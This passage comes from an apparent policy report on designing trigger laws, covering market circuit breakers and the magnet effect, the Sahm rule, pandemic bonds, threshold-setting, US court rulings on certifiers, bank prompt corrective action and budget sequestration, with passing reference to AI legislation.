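South Korea's experience in 2026 shows that markets can routinely cross even a higher threshold when volatility increases. Its rule halts trading for 20 minutes once the KOSPI index has been down 8% for more than a minute, with further thresholds at 15% and 20% (Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reported that a halt in June was the eleventh in the index's history and the fifth of the year. Trading stopped again on July 28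 and July 29, when investors were selling chip makers over doubts about AI spending (The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes another halt on October 15. That made at least eight halts in 2026, compared with six in all previous years. A drafter who wants a trigger to stay rare could tie the threshold to recent volatility, though the public would find that harder to follow than a fixed 8%.

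### The magnet effect

A share index does not fully meet one of the four requirements, because the traders bound by a halt also set the prices. If they sell faster as a halt approaches, the rule helps to cause the fall that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) use a model of optimistic and pessimistic investors to show how the prospect of a trading halt can make one more likely. Optimists normally borrow to buy extra shares. During a halt they cannot sell, whatever the news, and a loan they cannot pay down could ruin them, so they start to sell beforehand. The price then has to fall until pessimists will hold the shares, which brings it closer to the threshold that triggers the halt.

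The final version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) tests the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, including many days when the market fell without reaching a threshold. As the index came closer to a halt, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, large falls became more likely than large rises, and people traded more.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared minute-by-minute trading in China's CSI 300 futures with and without a circuit breaker. They found sudden price jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) in the ten trading days before the rule, and in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in force. Each percentage point that the index fell toward the breaker's 5% threshold raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points.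 In a control period without the breaker, the distance to where the threshold would have been made no significant difference.

However, Jian and colleagues found no magnet effect on the direction of prices. Even very close to the threshold, the futures price was about as likely to rise in the next minute as to fall. Volatility excluding the jumps did not increase significantly either. The positive result therefore rests on ten jumps in four unusual days, and it was not significant for one of the three futures contracts they examined.

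A much larger sample suggests the opposite. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 trading interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the threshold, and falling prices began to recover. Because these interruptions were short, traders had less to fear from them than from a closure until the next morning.

The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the American halts. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers nine halts in six countries that month and reports less trading and steadier prices just before most of them. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, by contrast, found large falls that accelerated toward the threshold, but warned that it was hard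 to tell what would have happened without it.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also rejected a magnet effect at 7% and 13%, largely because the S&P 500 kept falling after each halt and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is weak evidence because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad overnight news, so the effect had little time to appear.

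The 1997 trading halts suggest that traders react more strongly to an approaching threshold when the consequence is more severe. Stocks in the S&P 500 fell by about 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, which was to last 30 minutes. They fell by 0.10% a minute before the second, which traders knew would end the day. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought this consistent with a magnet effect at the second threshold, in which traders hurry to sell before trading stops, but would not conclude much from a single afternoon.

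The studies suggest that a magnet effect is likely enough that drafters should plan for it, especially where the consequence is severe and people can act quickly to avoid it. A company that expects a limit on some activity can rush to finish before the limit applies, much as a trader rushes to sell before a trading halt. Milder first steps and wider gaps between thresholds reduce the incentive to rush. A different indicator may also help, since the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* implies that tying a halt to volatility instead of the price level would weaken the effect.

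Chen and colleagues warn that testing a threshold on historical data can badly understate how often the rule will take effect, because people behaved differently before the rule existed.

### Unemployment and the Sahm rule

No single employer can move the national unemployment rate, so a magnet effect is less of a worry with a trigger based on it. The difficulty is identifying a recession quickly. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced on December 1, 2008, that one had begun in December 2007, so a law that waited for the announcement would have started a year late.

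The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster test in 2019, as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It takes three steps:

1. Average the unemployment rate over the latest three months.
2. Work out the same three-month average for each of the previous 12 months, and take the lowest.
3. Subtract the lowest from the latest. A difference of at least 0.5 percentage points signals a recession.

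The July 2024 unemployment rate came out on August 2. Unemployment had been 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months was 3.6%, from May to July 2023. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, so the rule signaled a recession.

No recession followed, and by October the difference was back below 0.5. Unemployment had risen partly because people, including many immigrants, were entering the labor force faster than employers could hire them. Sahm said at the time that she did not think the economy was in recession. The rule would have identified every American recession since 1970 in its early months, but it does not account for why unemployment is rising.

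A false alarm could have been expensive. Sahm's proposal set the first year of payments at 0.7% of gross domestic product, which would have been about $200 billion in 2024. A drafter could have required a second sign of recession, such as falling employment, but waiting for it would delay payments in a real recession.

Even a well-established statistic can be unavailable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics never published an unemployment rate for October 2025 because it did not collect the underlying survey data during that fall's government shutdown. A trigger law should name a substitute for missing data. It should also specify whether later revisions count, since otherwise a routine correction could create doubt about whether the law ever took effect.

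### How a look-back test can end help too early

The Sahm rule measures the change in unemployment, so it stops signaling once the rate settles at a higher level. This is acceptable for triggering a one-time payment but a serious flaw in a test that decides whether help continues.

The American law on extended unemployment benefits has this flaw, because its 120% test compares a state's insured unemployment rate with the average of the two previous years. Suppose a state's rate has been 2.5% for years, then jumps to 5.6%, above the 5% floor, and stays there:

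| Year of the slump | Average of the two previous years | Current rate as a share of that average | Extended benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 224% | On |
| Second | 4.05% | 138% | On |
| Third | 5.6% | 100% | Off |

By the third year, the slump has become part of the comparison, even though nothing has improved. The three-year comparison that Congress once allowed would have lowered the third-year average to 4.57% and raised the ratio to 123%, enough to keep the benefits on, but it would have failed in the fourth year.

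A better design uses different tests for starting and stopping. A rise in unemployment can start the benefits, which can then continue until the rate falls below a fixed level. The 1970 act partly allows this. A state can choose to pay extended benefits at an insured rate of 6% with no look-back, but the state in the example would miss that threshold by 0.4 points.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

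In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of bonds to pay for the response to epidemics in poor countries. Investors received high interest in return for the risk of losing some or all of their money, which would go to the affected countries if an outbreak met a list of conditions. Investors wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate, so the contracts relied on official counts of cases and deaths.

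The bonds' conditions for Ebola included at least 250 deaths and spread to a second country with at least 20 deaths there. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018 killed 2,287 people over almost two years, about nine times the 250 required. But only a handful of cases reached Uganda, so the second-country condition was not met and the bonds paid nothing. The World Bank sent Congo more than $60 million from a separate donor-funded pool, which officials had more discretion to release.

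Covid met the conditions slowly. The contracts required that 12 weeks pass from the start of the outbreak, along with minimum numbers of deaths in more than one country and evidence that cases were still growing in the poorer countries the scheme covered. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and called Covid a pandemic on March 11. The firm that checked the conditions confirmed the last of them only in mid-April, when more than 150,000 people had died worldwide. The scheme then paid out about $196 million for 64 countries, or roughly $3 million each.

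The indicators were hard to dispute, and investors could not control them. But they triggered payment too late, because money to contain an outbreak is most useful before the outbreak has killed hundreds of people and crossed a border. The growth test made this worse because it measured growth in countries that the virus reached late and that had few diagnostic tests.

The number of conditions was also a problem. Suppose a law has four conditions, and in a real crisis each has an 80% chance of being met in time. If they are independent, the chance that all four will be met is only 41%. If the law instead has three such conditions and requires any two, the chance is about 90%, but false alarms are more common. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met when there is no crisis, the four-condition version gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 periods, and the two-of-three version about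 once in 36. Real indicators tend to move together, which narrows the gap, but each additional condition that must be met still makes the law less likely to take effect.

### Setting the threshold

The general rule is to act when

*probability of the harm, given the signal × loss avoided by acting > cost of acting*

If a measure costs $10 billion and avoids $40 billion of losses in a real crisis, it is worth taking whenever the probability of a crisis is above 25%. A threshold can therefore be a good one even if most of the signals it produces are false alarms.

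Suppose a country has 10 crises and 90 calm years in a century, and a drafter can choose among three thresholds for the same indicator. The last column is $40 billion for every crisis caught minus $10 billion for every signal.

| Threshold | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of signals that are real | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 1 | 20 | 31% | $70 billion |
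| Middle | 8 | 2 | 10 | 44% | $140 billion |
| High | 4 | 6 | 1 | 80% | $110 billion |

All three thresholds pass the 25% test on average, but the middle one is the best. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 13 signals, of which 4 (31%) are real, so the extra signals are worth having. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 11 signals, of which only one (9%) is real, so they do more harm than good. A drafter should therefore apply the test to the weakest signals that a threshold lets in, since a good average can hide a group of signals that are mostly false.

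The best threshold depends on the cost of the measure it triggers. If the measure costs $3 billion, the break-even probability falls to 7.5% and the low threshold is best. If it costs $15 billion, the break-even probability rises to 37.5% and the high threshold is best. One law can use both, triggering a cheap step such as inspections or reporting at a low threshold and the expensive measure at a higher one.

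The later a measure starts, the less loss it avoids. If the indicator moves so late that acting saves only $20 billion per crisis, the break-even probability doubles to 50%. The middle threshold then loses $20 billion over the century, and only the high one still produces a net gain. Making an indicator steadier can cause the same problem. South Korea's one-minute wait, Germany's three days above 100 and Sahm's three-month average all filter out brief movements, but they also delay the measure. A minute matters little to a trading halt, but in an outbreak that doubles every week, a 12-week wait turns one case into 4,096.

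False alarms also give opponents a reason to remove the trigger, a harm the table leaves out. China's regulator abandoned its circuit breaker after two bad days. If a false alarm would probably end the law, a drafter should count the loss of the law's benefits in all later crises as part of that harm.

For recessions, a drafter can fill in such a table from decades of data, and anyone proposing an unemployment threshold in an AI bill should do so. No comparable record exists for a capability that no AI model has yet had, so the drafter has to use judgment to estimate both the probability and the loss. The drafter should write down the estimates behind the threshold so that a later legislature can see which were wrong.

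## Choosing who certifies that the condition is met

A threshold has no effect until somebody declares that the indicator has crossed it. A computer does this within a second for American trading halts, but most laws need a person because the figures arrive late, are later revised or fit the statute's wording only loosely. That person can delay, pick a convenient measure or refuse, which leaves the certifier to make the political choice that the law was supposed to settle in advance.

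A reluctant certifier can cancel a trigger's advantage over waiting for a crisis. In the earlier illustration, an enacted trigger had an 80% chance of taking effect when it should, and it was better than waiting if that chance was above 50%. If the 80% covers only whether the indicator moves in time, and a president who dislikes the measure would certify the condition only half the time, the trigger's chance of taking effect falls to 40% and waiting is better.

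In the United States, the Constitution also limits who can certify that the condition is met. Courts have ruled on how much Congress may delegate to a certifier and on who may fire one.

### Conditional statutes from 1813 to 1935

In 1809 Congress banned trade with Britain and France, which were at war and seizing American ships. The ban lapsed in 1810, and Congress replaced it with a trigger. If one country stopped violating American neutral trade, the president would proclaim that it had. If the other did not follow within three months, the ban would return against that country alone. President James Madison proclaimed in November 1810 that France had revoked its decrees. Britain did not follow, the ban on its goods returned in February 1811, and officials seized the cargo of the *Aurora*, which had sailed from Liverpool.

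In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the cargo's owner argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. The Supreme Court answered that Congress could revive the 1809 act "either expressly or conditionally", and trigger laws have been constitutional ever since. The ruling left Madison's doubtful finding in place. He had relied on a letter from the French foreign minister, and France went on seizing American ships.

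The Tariff Act of 1890 left more to the president's judgment. It let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but required the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Rates already written into the act would then apply. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld this because it saw the president as a "mere agent" of Congress, finding the fact on which Congress's decision depended. Two justices disagreed on that point, with reason, because deciding whether a foreign tariff is unreasonable takes much more judgment than reading a number from a table.

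The Tariff Act of 1922 had the president calculate the consequence as well as certify the condition. If a duty failed to equalize production costs at home and in the main competing country, he was to raise or lower it by up to half. After an investigation by the Tariff Commission, President Calvin Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. In 1928 a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the increase in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States*. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow.

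The Court has struck down a statute for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's case comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). In one of those cases, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but had not stated when he should do so. A trigger law with a written condition and threshold avoids that defect.

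### Delegation rulings since 2025

The Supreme Court upheld the test in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies whatever is "sufficient" to subsidize service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. In the first quarter of 2022, it set the charge at 25.2% of the revenue it counts for this purpose. The challengers argued that the charge was a tax, so Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The Court refused, six to three, to create a special rule for taxes, but repeated that Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action affects the whole economy.

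Congress could therefore let an agency set the rate of an AI tax under a clear enough standard. But the three dissenters, Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, would have required the statute to set a rate or perhaps a cap. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an essay from the Cato Institute, argues that nothing in the precedents prevents the Court from striking down a law in a future case. Writing the rates into the statute would reduce that risk with little effort.

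The same ruling matters for any trigger that relies on outside testers. The Supreme Court allowed a private nonprofit company to project the subsidy program's costs and add up the carriers' revenue estimates because the FCC appoints the company's board, can revise its figures and makes the final decision. In 1936, the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry. A private laboratory could run the tests for an AI trigger, but a government official with the power to reject the results should certify them.

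Congress also has to state the consequence clearly, as the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) shows. A 1977 law gives a president who declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad a list of economic powers. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs. Six justices held that the law did not authorize any tariffs, because the list does not mention tariffs or duties, so they did not need to decide whether the emergencies were real. A trigger law that let an agency "regulate" AI companies once unemployment passed 8% would probably not authorize a tax on them either.

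The Court has not rushed to revisit delegation since then. In June 2026 it declined to hear an environmental case about the limits on Congress's power (Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). Bloomberg Law's *Border Wall Case May Send Rare Constitutional Test to High Court* identified another possible test, a challenge to the homeland security secretary's power to waive laws that impede a border wall. In a separate case, the justices overturned an order on November 9 that had halted wall construction in the Big Bend region of Texas (García, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall project to resume*).

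### *Bowsher v. Synar* and the 1985 budget law

Gramm-Rudman-Hollings had an elaborate system for certifying that the deficit exceeded the year's target. The Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) describes the steps:

1. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which works for Congress, each estimated the deficit.
2. If it was too high, each office calculated the necessary cuts program by program, and the two sent a joint report to the comptroller general, who heads GAO.
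3. The comptroller general reviewed their figures and reported his own conclusions to the president.
4. The president had to order exactly those cuts, without changing a number.
5. The order took effect unless Congress first reduced spending by other means.

The House wanted the comptroller general in the process because it expected OMB to favor the president. Ronald Reagan signed the bill but objected that the comptroller general's role was unconstitutional. Representative Mike Synar, who had voted against the bill, sued within hours.

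The Supreme Court struck the role down by seven votes to two. Congress could remove a comptroller general by joint resolution, for reasons as loose as "inefficiency", and the Court held that nobody whom Congress can fire in this way may execute the laws. The power mattered even though Congress was unlikely to use it, because the justices agreed with the lower court that an officer has to fear, and so obey, whoever can remove him.

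The comptroller general had to judge disputed facts and interpret the act to produce his numbers. The Supreme Court called that kind of work "the very essence of 'execution'" of a law, although the act's defenders had argued that he was only doing arithmetic. A drafter therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling a certifier's work technical if it involves judgment.

Congress had expected a lawsuit and written a fallback into the law. Without the comptroller general, the joint report would go to a temporary committee of both chambers, which had five days to turn it into a resolution. Both chambers then had to vote on the resolution without amendments, and the president had to sign it. The law could still operate this way, but the cuts were no longer automatic, because a majority in either chamber could stop them by voting no. The $11.7 billion of cuts already ordered for fiscal year 1986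 stayed in effect because Congress voted to reaffirm them in July 1986.

In 1987 Congress made the spending cuts automatic again by giving the final say to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, the office the House had distrusted. A drafter who expects a court challenge should name a backup certifier, so that the cuts don't again require a vote in Congress if a court disqualifies the first one.

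### Certifiers whom the president can fire

After *Bowsher*, Congress could still protect a certifier by creating an independent agency under *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Only the president could remove the agency's members, and only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended that option on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause under the statute. Six justices upheld the firings, overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor* and held that the president must be able to remove at will officers who exercise executive power.

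Together, the two rulings mean that a federal officer who certifies a condition by exercising judgment must usually be someone the president can fire. A president who opposes a trigger can dismiss a certifier who is about to act and look for a more cooperative replacement. The firing would be public and might hurt the president politically, but the statute could no longer prevent it.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. The Supreme Court left its status open, to the extent that it follows in the tradition of the early national banks. Ballotpedia reported that on the same day the Court voted five to four to keep in place an order preventing Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while litigation continues. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* notes that Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority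 opinions. Relying on these rulings to make the Federal Reserve the certifier of AI job losses would be risky, because the historical argument for protecting it weakens as its duties move further from central banking.

A safer approach is to leave the certifier nothing to judge. The statute can refer to a figure that the government already publishes for other purposes and require an official to post a notice by a fixed date. It can also make the consequence start the next day if no notice appears, and allow affected people to sue. States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal executive and each state's constitution governs its officers.

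### Comparing four kinds of certifier

| Certifier | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical agency | On a fixed schedule, often monthly | High for measurement | Career staff produce the figures, but a president may be able to fire the head | Low for one month's figure, higher for budgets and methods |
| Independent expert body | Weeks to a year or more | Highest when the condition needs judgment | Depends on who appoints, pays and removes the members | Moderate, including vacancies and ties to industry |
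| Minister or president | Minutes, or never | Comes from advisers | None from the government of the day | Highest |
| Court | Hours for an urgent order, often years for a full case | High for reading a statute, low for technical facts | High, especially where judges serve for life | Low, though a court acts only when somebody sues |

A statistical agency is the best choice when a published number measures the condition. Its staff follow the same method every month, whether or not a law depends on the result. Politicians can still put pressure on the agency. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the two previous months by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The commissioner does not collect the data or calculate the estimates, so the firing could not change that month's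 numbers, but repeated firings could affect what the agency measures and how. A law that depends on an official statistic should specify the method in advance, and the law's substitute for missing data should also apply if the agency changes its method.

Some conditions need expert judgment, such as whether an epidemic is out of control or, for an AI safety institute, whether a model has a dangerous capability. Experts can weigh evidence that no single number captures, but they take longer to agree. The committee that dates American recessions could take a year to identify the one that began in 2007 because no payments depended on its answer.

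Ministers, presidents and other politicians can certify a condition as quickly or slowly as they want. Missouri's attorney general, who supported the state's abortion ban, certified within minutes that its condition had been met, while German state leaders who wanted to reopen found reasons not to apply the emergency brake. A leader may also declare a condition met because the power it triggers is useful. The law professor Dan Farber argues in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right* (2026) that broad delegations for emergencies and national security invite abuse. An elected certifier is most defensible when the condition is a political judgment, since voters can at least punish a bad judgment.

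Courts rarely certify first, but American labor law uses them as a check. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president who thinks a strike or lockout threatens national health or safety must first appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a federal judge to halt it. In October 2002, a judge ordered West Coast ports to reopen on the day the government asked. A judge can therefore move quickly when the facts are obvious, but technical disputes over an AI model's abilities would take longer, and the losing side would appeal.

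Combining certifiers often works better than choosing one. A statistical agency can measure the condition, an official with no discretion can publish the notice, and a court can order the official to publish it. The 1970 law on extended unemployment benefits comes close to this arrangement.

### Prompt corrective action for banks

In banking, the certifier has usually been the same regulator whose delays the law was meant to prevent. More than 1,000 American savings and loan institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Regulators had often kept insolvent ones open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take specified measures as a bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do.

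The table shows the tiers now in force, using two of the four main ratios. Safer assets count at less than their full value in risk-weighted assets, while all assets count equally in the leverage ratio.

| Tier | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
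| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must do more, such as forcing a share sale or merger or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Same test | Regulators must generally take over the bank within 90 days |

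More than 300 banks failed from 2008 through 2010. GAO's 2011 review found that regulators had generally followed the required steps, but that every bank that entered the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that never went through the process. Capital was a late indicator because a bank's loans had usually been going bad for a long time before it reported a shortage. A joint 2011 review by the banking regulators' inspectors general reached a similar conclusion, though it found that regulators had closed critically undercapitalized banks promptly.

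In at least one case, the certifier helped a bank avoid the threshold. In the spring of 2008, IndyMac, a large California lender, was about to lose its top-tier rating of "well capitalized." The Treasury's inspector general found that a senior official at IndyMac's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let the bank count $18 million received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March. IndyMac kept the rating on paper and failed in July, costing the insurance fund more than $10 billion. The law set the thresholds but relied on the regulator to accept or reject the bank's figures.

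Silicon Valley Bank was well capitalized when it failed on March 10, 2023, one day after customers had withdrawn $42 billion. Higher interest rates had cut the value of its bonds by about $15 billion, nearly as much as its owners' entire stake, but accounting rules let it leave most of that loss out when calculating its capital. In its own review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 open supervisory warnings at the bank, about three times the number at similar banks. Supervisors had seen many of the problems but were slow to force the bank to fix them.

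The 1991 law thus reduced delay at the end of a bank's decline but not earlier, when action would have saved more. Before capital falls, regulators still choose whether to act. In 2024 GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on unsafe practices instead of capital alone. Such triggers would take effect sooner, but deciding whether a practice is unsafe takes more judgment than reading a capital ratio, so regulators would regain some of the discretion Congress tried to remove.

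### Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board

Congress tried to separate certification from the choice of cuts in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The act created the Independent Payment Advisory Board, with 15 voting members, to limit spending in Medicare, the federal health program for older people and some people with disabilities. The chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare would certify whether the condition was met. Each year from 2013, the actuary compared projected growth in spending per enrollee over a five-year period with a target. The target was at first an average of general and medical inflation, and would later be economic growth per person plus one percentage point.

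If projected growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings that did not ration care, raise premiums or cut benefits. The health secretary would then carry out the proposal unless Congress passed a substitute. The substitute had to save as much as the board's proposal, unless three-fifths of the Senate voted to relax that requirement.

The agency could remove the actuary, a career official, only for cause, but that protection had limits. In 2003 the agency's head threatened to punish Richard Foster, the chief actuary, if he gave Congress his cost estimates for a new drug benefit, which were more than $100 billion above the figure legislators were using. Foster kept his job, and Congress passed the bill without seeing his estimates.

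Spending growth slowed, so the trigger never took effect. In 2013 the actuary projected growth of 1.15% a year, below the target of 3.03%. Medicare's trustees predicted in 2016 that growth would exceed the target the next year, but it did not. Presidents Obama and Trump never nominated anyone to the board, and Congress abolished it in February 2018.

The vacancies alone would not have stopped the cuts, because the health secretary had to write a proposal if the board did not. Opponents therefore could not disable the law by refusing to confirm members. But a single official, whom the president could fire at will, would then have made the choices Congress had meant for an independent board.

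## Choosing the consequence: a penalty or the policy itself

Legislators who agree on a measure can write a policy trigger, which puts the measure into effect once the certifier has acted. Those who agree only that a problem needs solving sometimes fall back on a penalty trigger, as Congress did when it invented sequestration in Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. Phil Gramm, one of the senators behind that law, later said the aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*.

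### Why a harsher penalty can be a weaker threat

A penalty trigger has to be harsh enough that legislators would prefer a deal. But they can also cancel the penalty, and the harsher it is, the more they will want to. If they expect to cancel it, they have little reason to make a deal to avoid it.

Suppose two parties are negotiating an unpopular package of tax increases and spending cuts in a two-stage game. If they fail to make a deal in the first stage, they decide in the second whether to let the penalty run or cancel it. The deal would cause each party 4 points of political pain. Cancelling the penalty would also be painful, because the parties would have to pass a new law and break a public promise.

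| Cost of the penalty | Cost of cancelling it | What the parties do if there is no deal | Cost of failing to agree | Do they make the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Let it run | 2 | No |
| 6 | 3 | Cancel it | 3 | No |
| 12 | 3 | Cancel it | 3 | No |
| 6 | 5 | Cancel it | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 8 | Let it run | 6 | Yes |

The parties look ahead to the second stage, where they will choose whichever option means the smaller loss. If they fail to make a deal, they will lose the smaller of the two numbers on the left, so they make the deal only if that number is above 4. Doubling the penalty from 6 to 12 changes nothing. In practice it could even weaken the threat, because voters readily forgive legislators for stopping cuts that would close hospitals or airports.

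A drafter therefore often gains more by making the penalty harder to cancel than by making it harsher. The fourth row also shows that a penalty can work even if nobody would carry it out. In 1990, sequestration was about to cut unprotected programs by roughly 50%. Stopping it required Congress and President George H. W. Bush to agree on a law, and they replaced it with a deficit-reduction deal.

The table applies when both parties suffer equally. If the penalty does 2 units of harm to one party and 6 to the other, the first party prefers the penalty to the deal. It can refuse to negotiate and then refuse to cancel the penalty. A penalty trigger needs to be worse than the deal for everyone whose agreement the deal requires.

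### The Budget Control Act of 2011

Congress passed the Budget Control Act in August 2011, when House Republicans refused to let the government borrow more without spending cuts. The act capped discretionary spending, which Congress votes on every year, for ten years. It also created a joint committee, with six members from each party, to propose at least $1.5 trillion in further deficit reduction, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) explains. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion of that reduction, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. After an allowance for lower interest payments, the cuts came to $984 billion over nine years, or about $109 billion a year.

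Half of the cuts had to come from defense and half from domestic programs. The negotiators expected Republicans to fear the defense cuts and Democrats to fear the domestic ones. But the act exempted Social Security, Medicaid and food assistance, which Democrats most wanted to protect, and limited the Medicare cut to 2%. Many Republicans elected in 2010 cared more about reducing spending than about protecting the defense budget. So the penalty was milder for some members of both parties than the even split made it appear.

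On November 21, 2011, the committee's leaders announced that it had failed. Republicans had refused large tax increases, and Democrats had refused to cut benefits without them. The automatic cuts were still more than 13 months away, and each side hoped to win the election in between.

In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts to March 1 and reduced them by $24 billion. President Obama then ordered about $85 billion of cuts for the rest of the fiscal year. These were 7.8% for most defense accounts, 5% for most domestic programs funded yearly and 2% for Medicare. Agencies sent employees home without pay. In April this included air traffic controllers, which delayed flights. In less than a week, Congress passed a bill that let the aviation agency move money to bring the controllers back.

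Congress left most of the other cuts in place that year. In December 2013 it passed the first of four laws that raised the caps, each for two fiscal years.

| Law | Increase in the defense and domestic caps combined | New end date for the automatic cuts to mandatory spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $44 billion for 2014 and $18 billion for 2015 | 2023 |
| 2015 | $50 billion for 2016 and $30 billion for 2017 | 2025 |
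| 2018 | $143 billion for 2018 and $153 billion for 2019 | 2027 |
| 2019 | $168 billion for 2020 and $153 billion for 2021 | 2029 |

The joint committee's failure lowered the two caps by about $91 billion a year. The first two laws reversed between a fifth and just over half of that cut. The last two reversed all of it and part of the original savings. For 2019, the caps and the automatic reductions together would have left spending $195 billion below its inflation-adjusted 2011 level, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the 2018 law, the difference was $42 billion.

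The equal threat to defense and domestic spending was meant to force a deal on the deficit, but it produced deals to spend more on both, because neither party would relax one cap without a similar increase in the other. Because each law lasted only two years, the next drop kept getting steeper. In April 2019, the Congressional Research Service (2019) calculated that without a new law the caps would fall by $126 billion, or 10%, in a single year, and Congress raised them again four months later.

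The act probably restrained spending in its early years. Discretionary spending fell by 17% after adjusting for inflation from 2011 to 2018, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Discretionary Appropriations Under the Budget Control Act* (2019). Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were winding down and the stimulus spending of 2009 was running out.

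### Why the 2% Medicare cut survived

The original law would have ended the Medicare cut in 2021, but Congress has extended the cuts to mandatory spending through fiscal year 2033, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026).

One reason is that the cut is small and few patients notice it. On a doctor's bill of $100, a patient typically pays $20 and Medicare pays $80. The cut lowers Medicare's payment to $78.40 and leaves the patient's share unchanged. Hospitals, doctors and insurers receive less, but Rosso (2023) explains in *Medicare and Budget Sequestration* that benefits generally stay the same. A separate budget rule, Statutory PAYGO, could cut Medicare by up to 4%, but when Rosso wrote, Congress had always prevented those cuts.

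The second reason is that Congress uses the cut to pay for other things. Extending it by a year counts as a saving, even if that year is a decade away, so legislators can use it to offset new spending today. In 2014 Congress reversed a reduction in pension increases for many military retirees and extended the cuts by a year in the same law. In 2020 it suspended the Medicare cut during the pandemic and again added a year at the end. The appropriations act of 2026 added five months, partly to offset its own cost, according to Forvis Mazars' *Consolidated Appropriations Act 2026 Key Health Provisions* (2026).

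The savings from the Medicare cut have grown with the program. The Congressional Research Service (2026) estimates that the cut will save about $27.4 billion in fiscal year 2027, compared with $2.9 billion from defense and $7.9 billion from other programs. Anyone who wants to repeal the cut has to explain how to replace that money.

In terms of the game, the Medicare cut survived because legislators preferred keeping it to cancelling it. For the same reason, it was never going to force the deal that a penalty trigger is meant to produce. It has become a routine source of savings, which may still be useful.

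### Italy's VAT clauses

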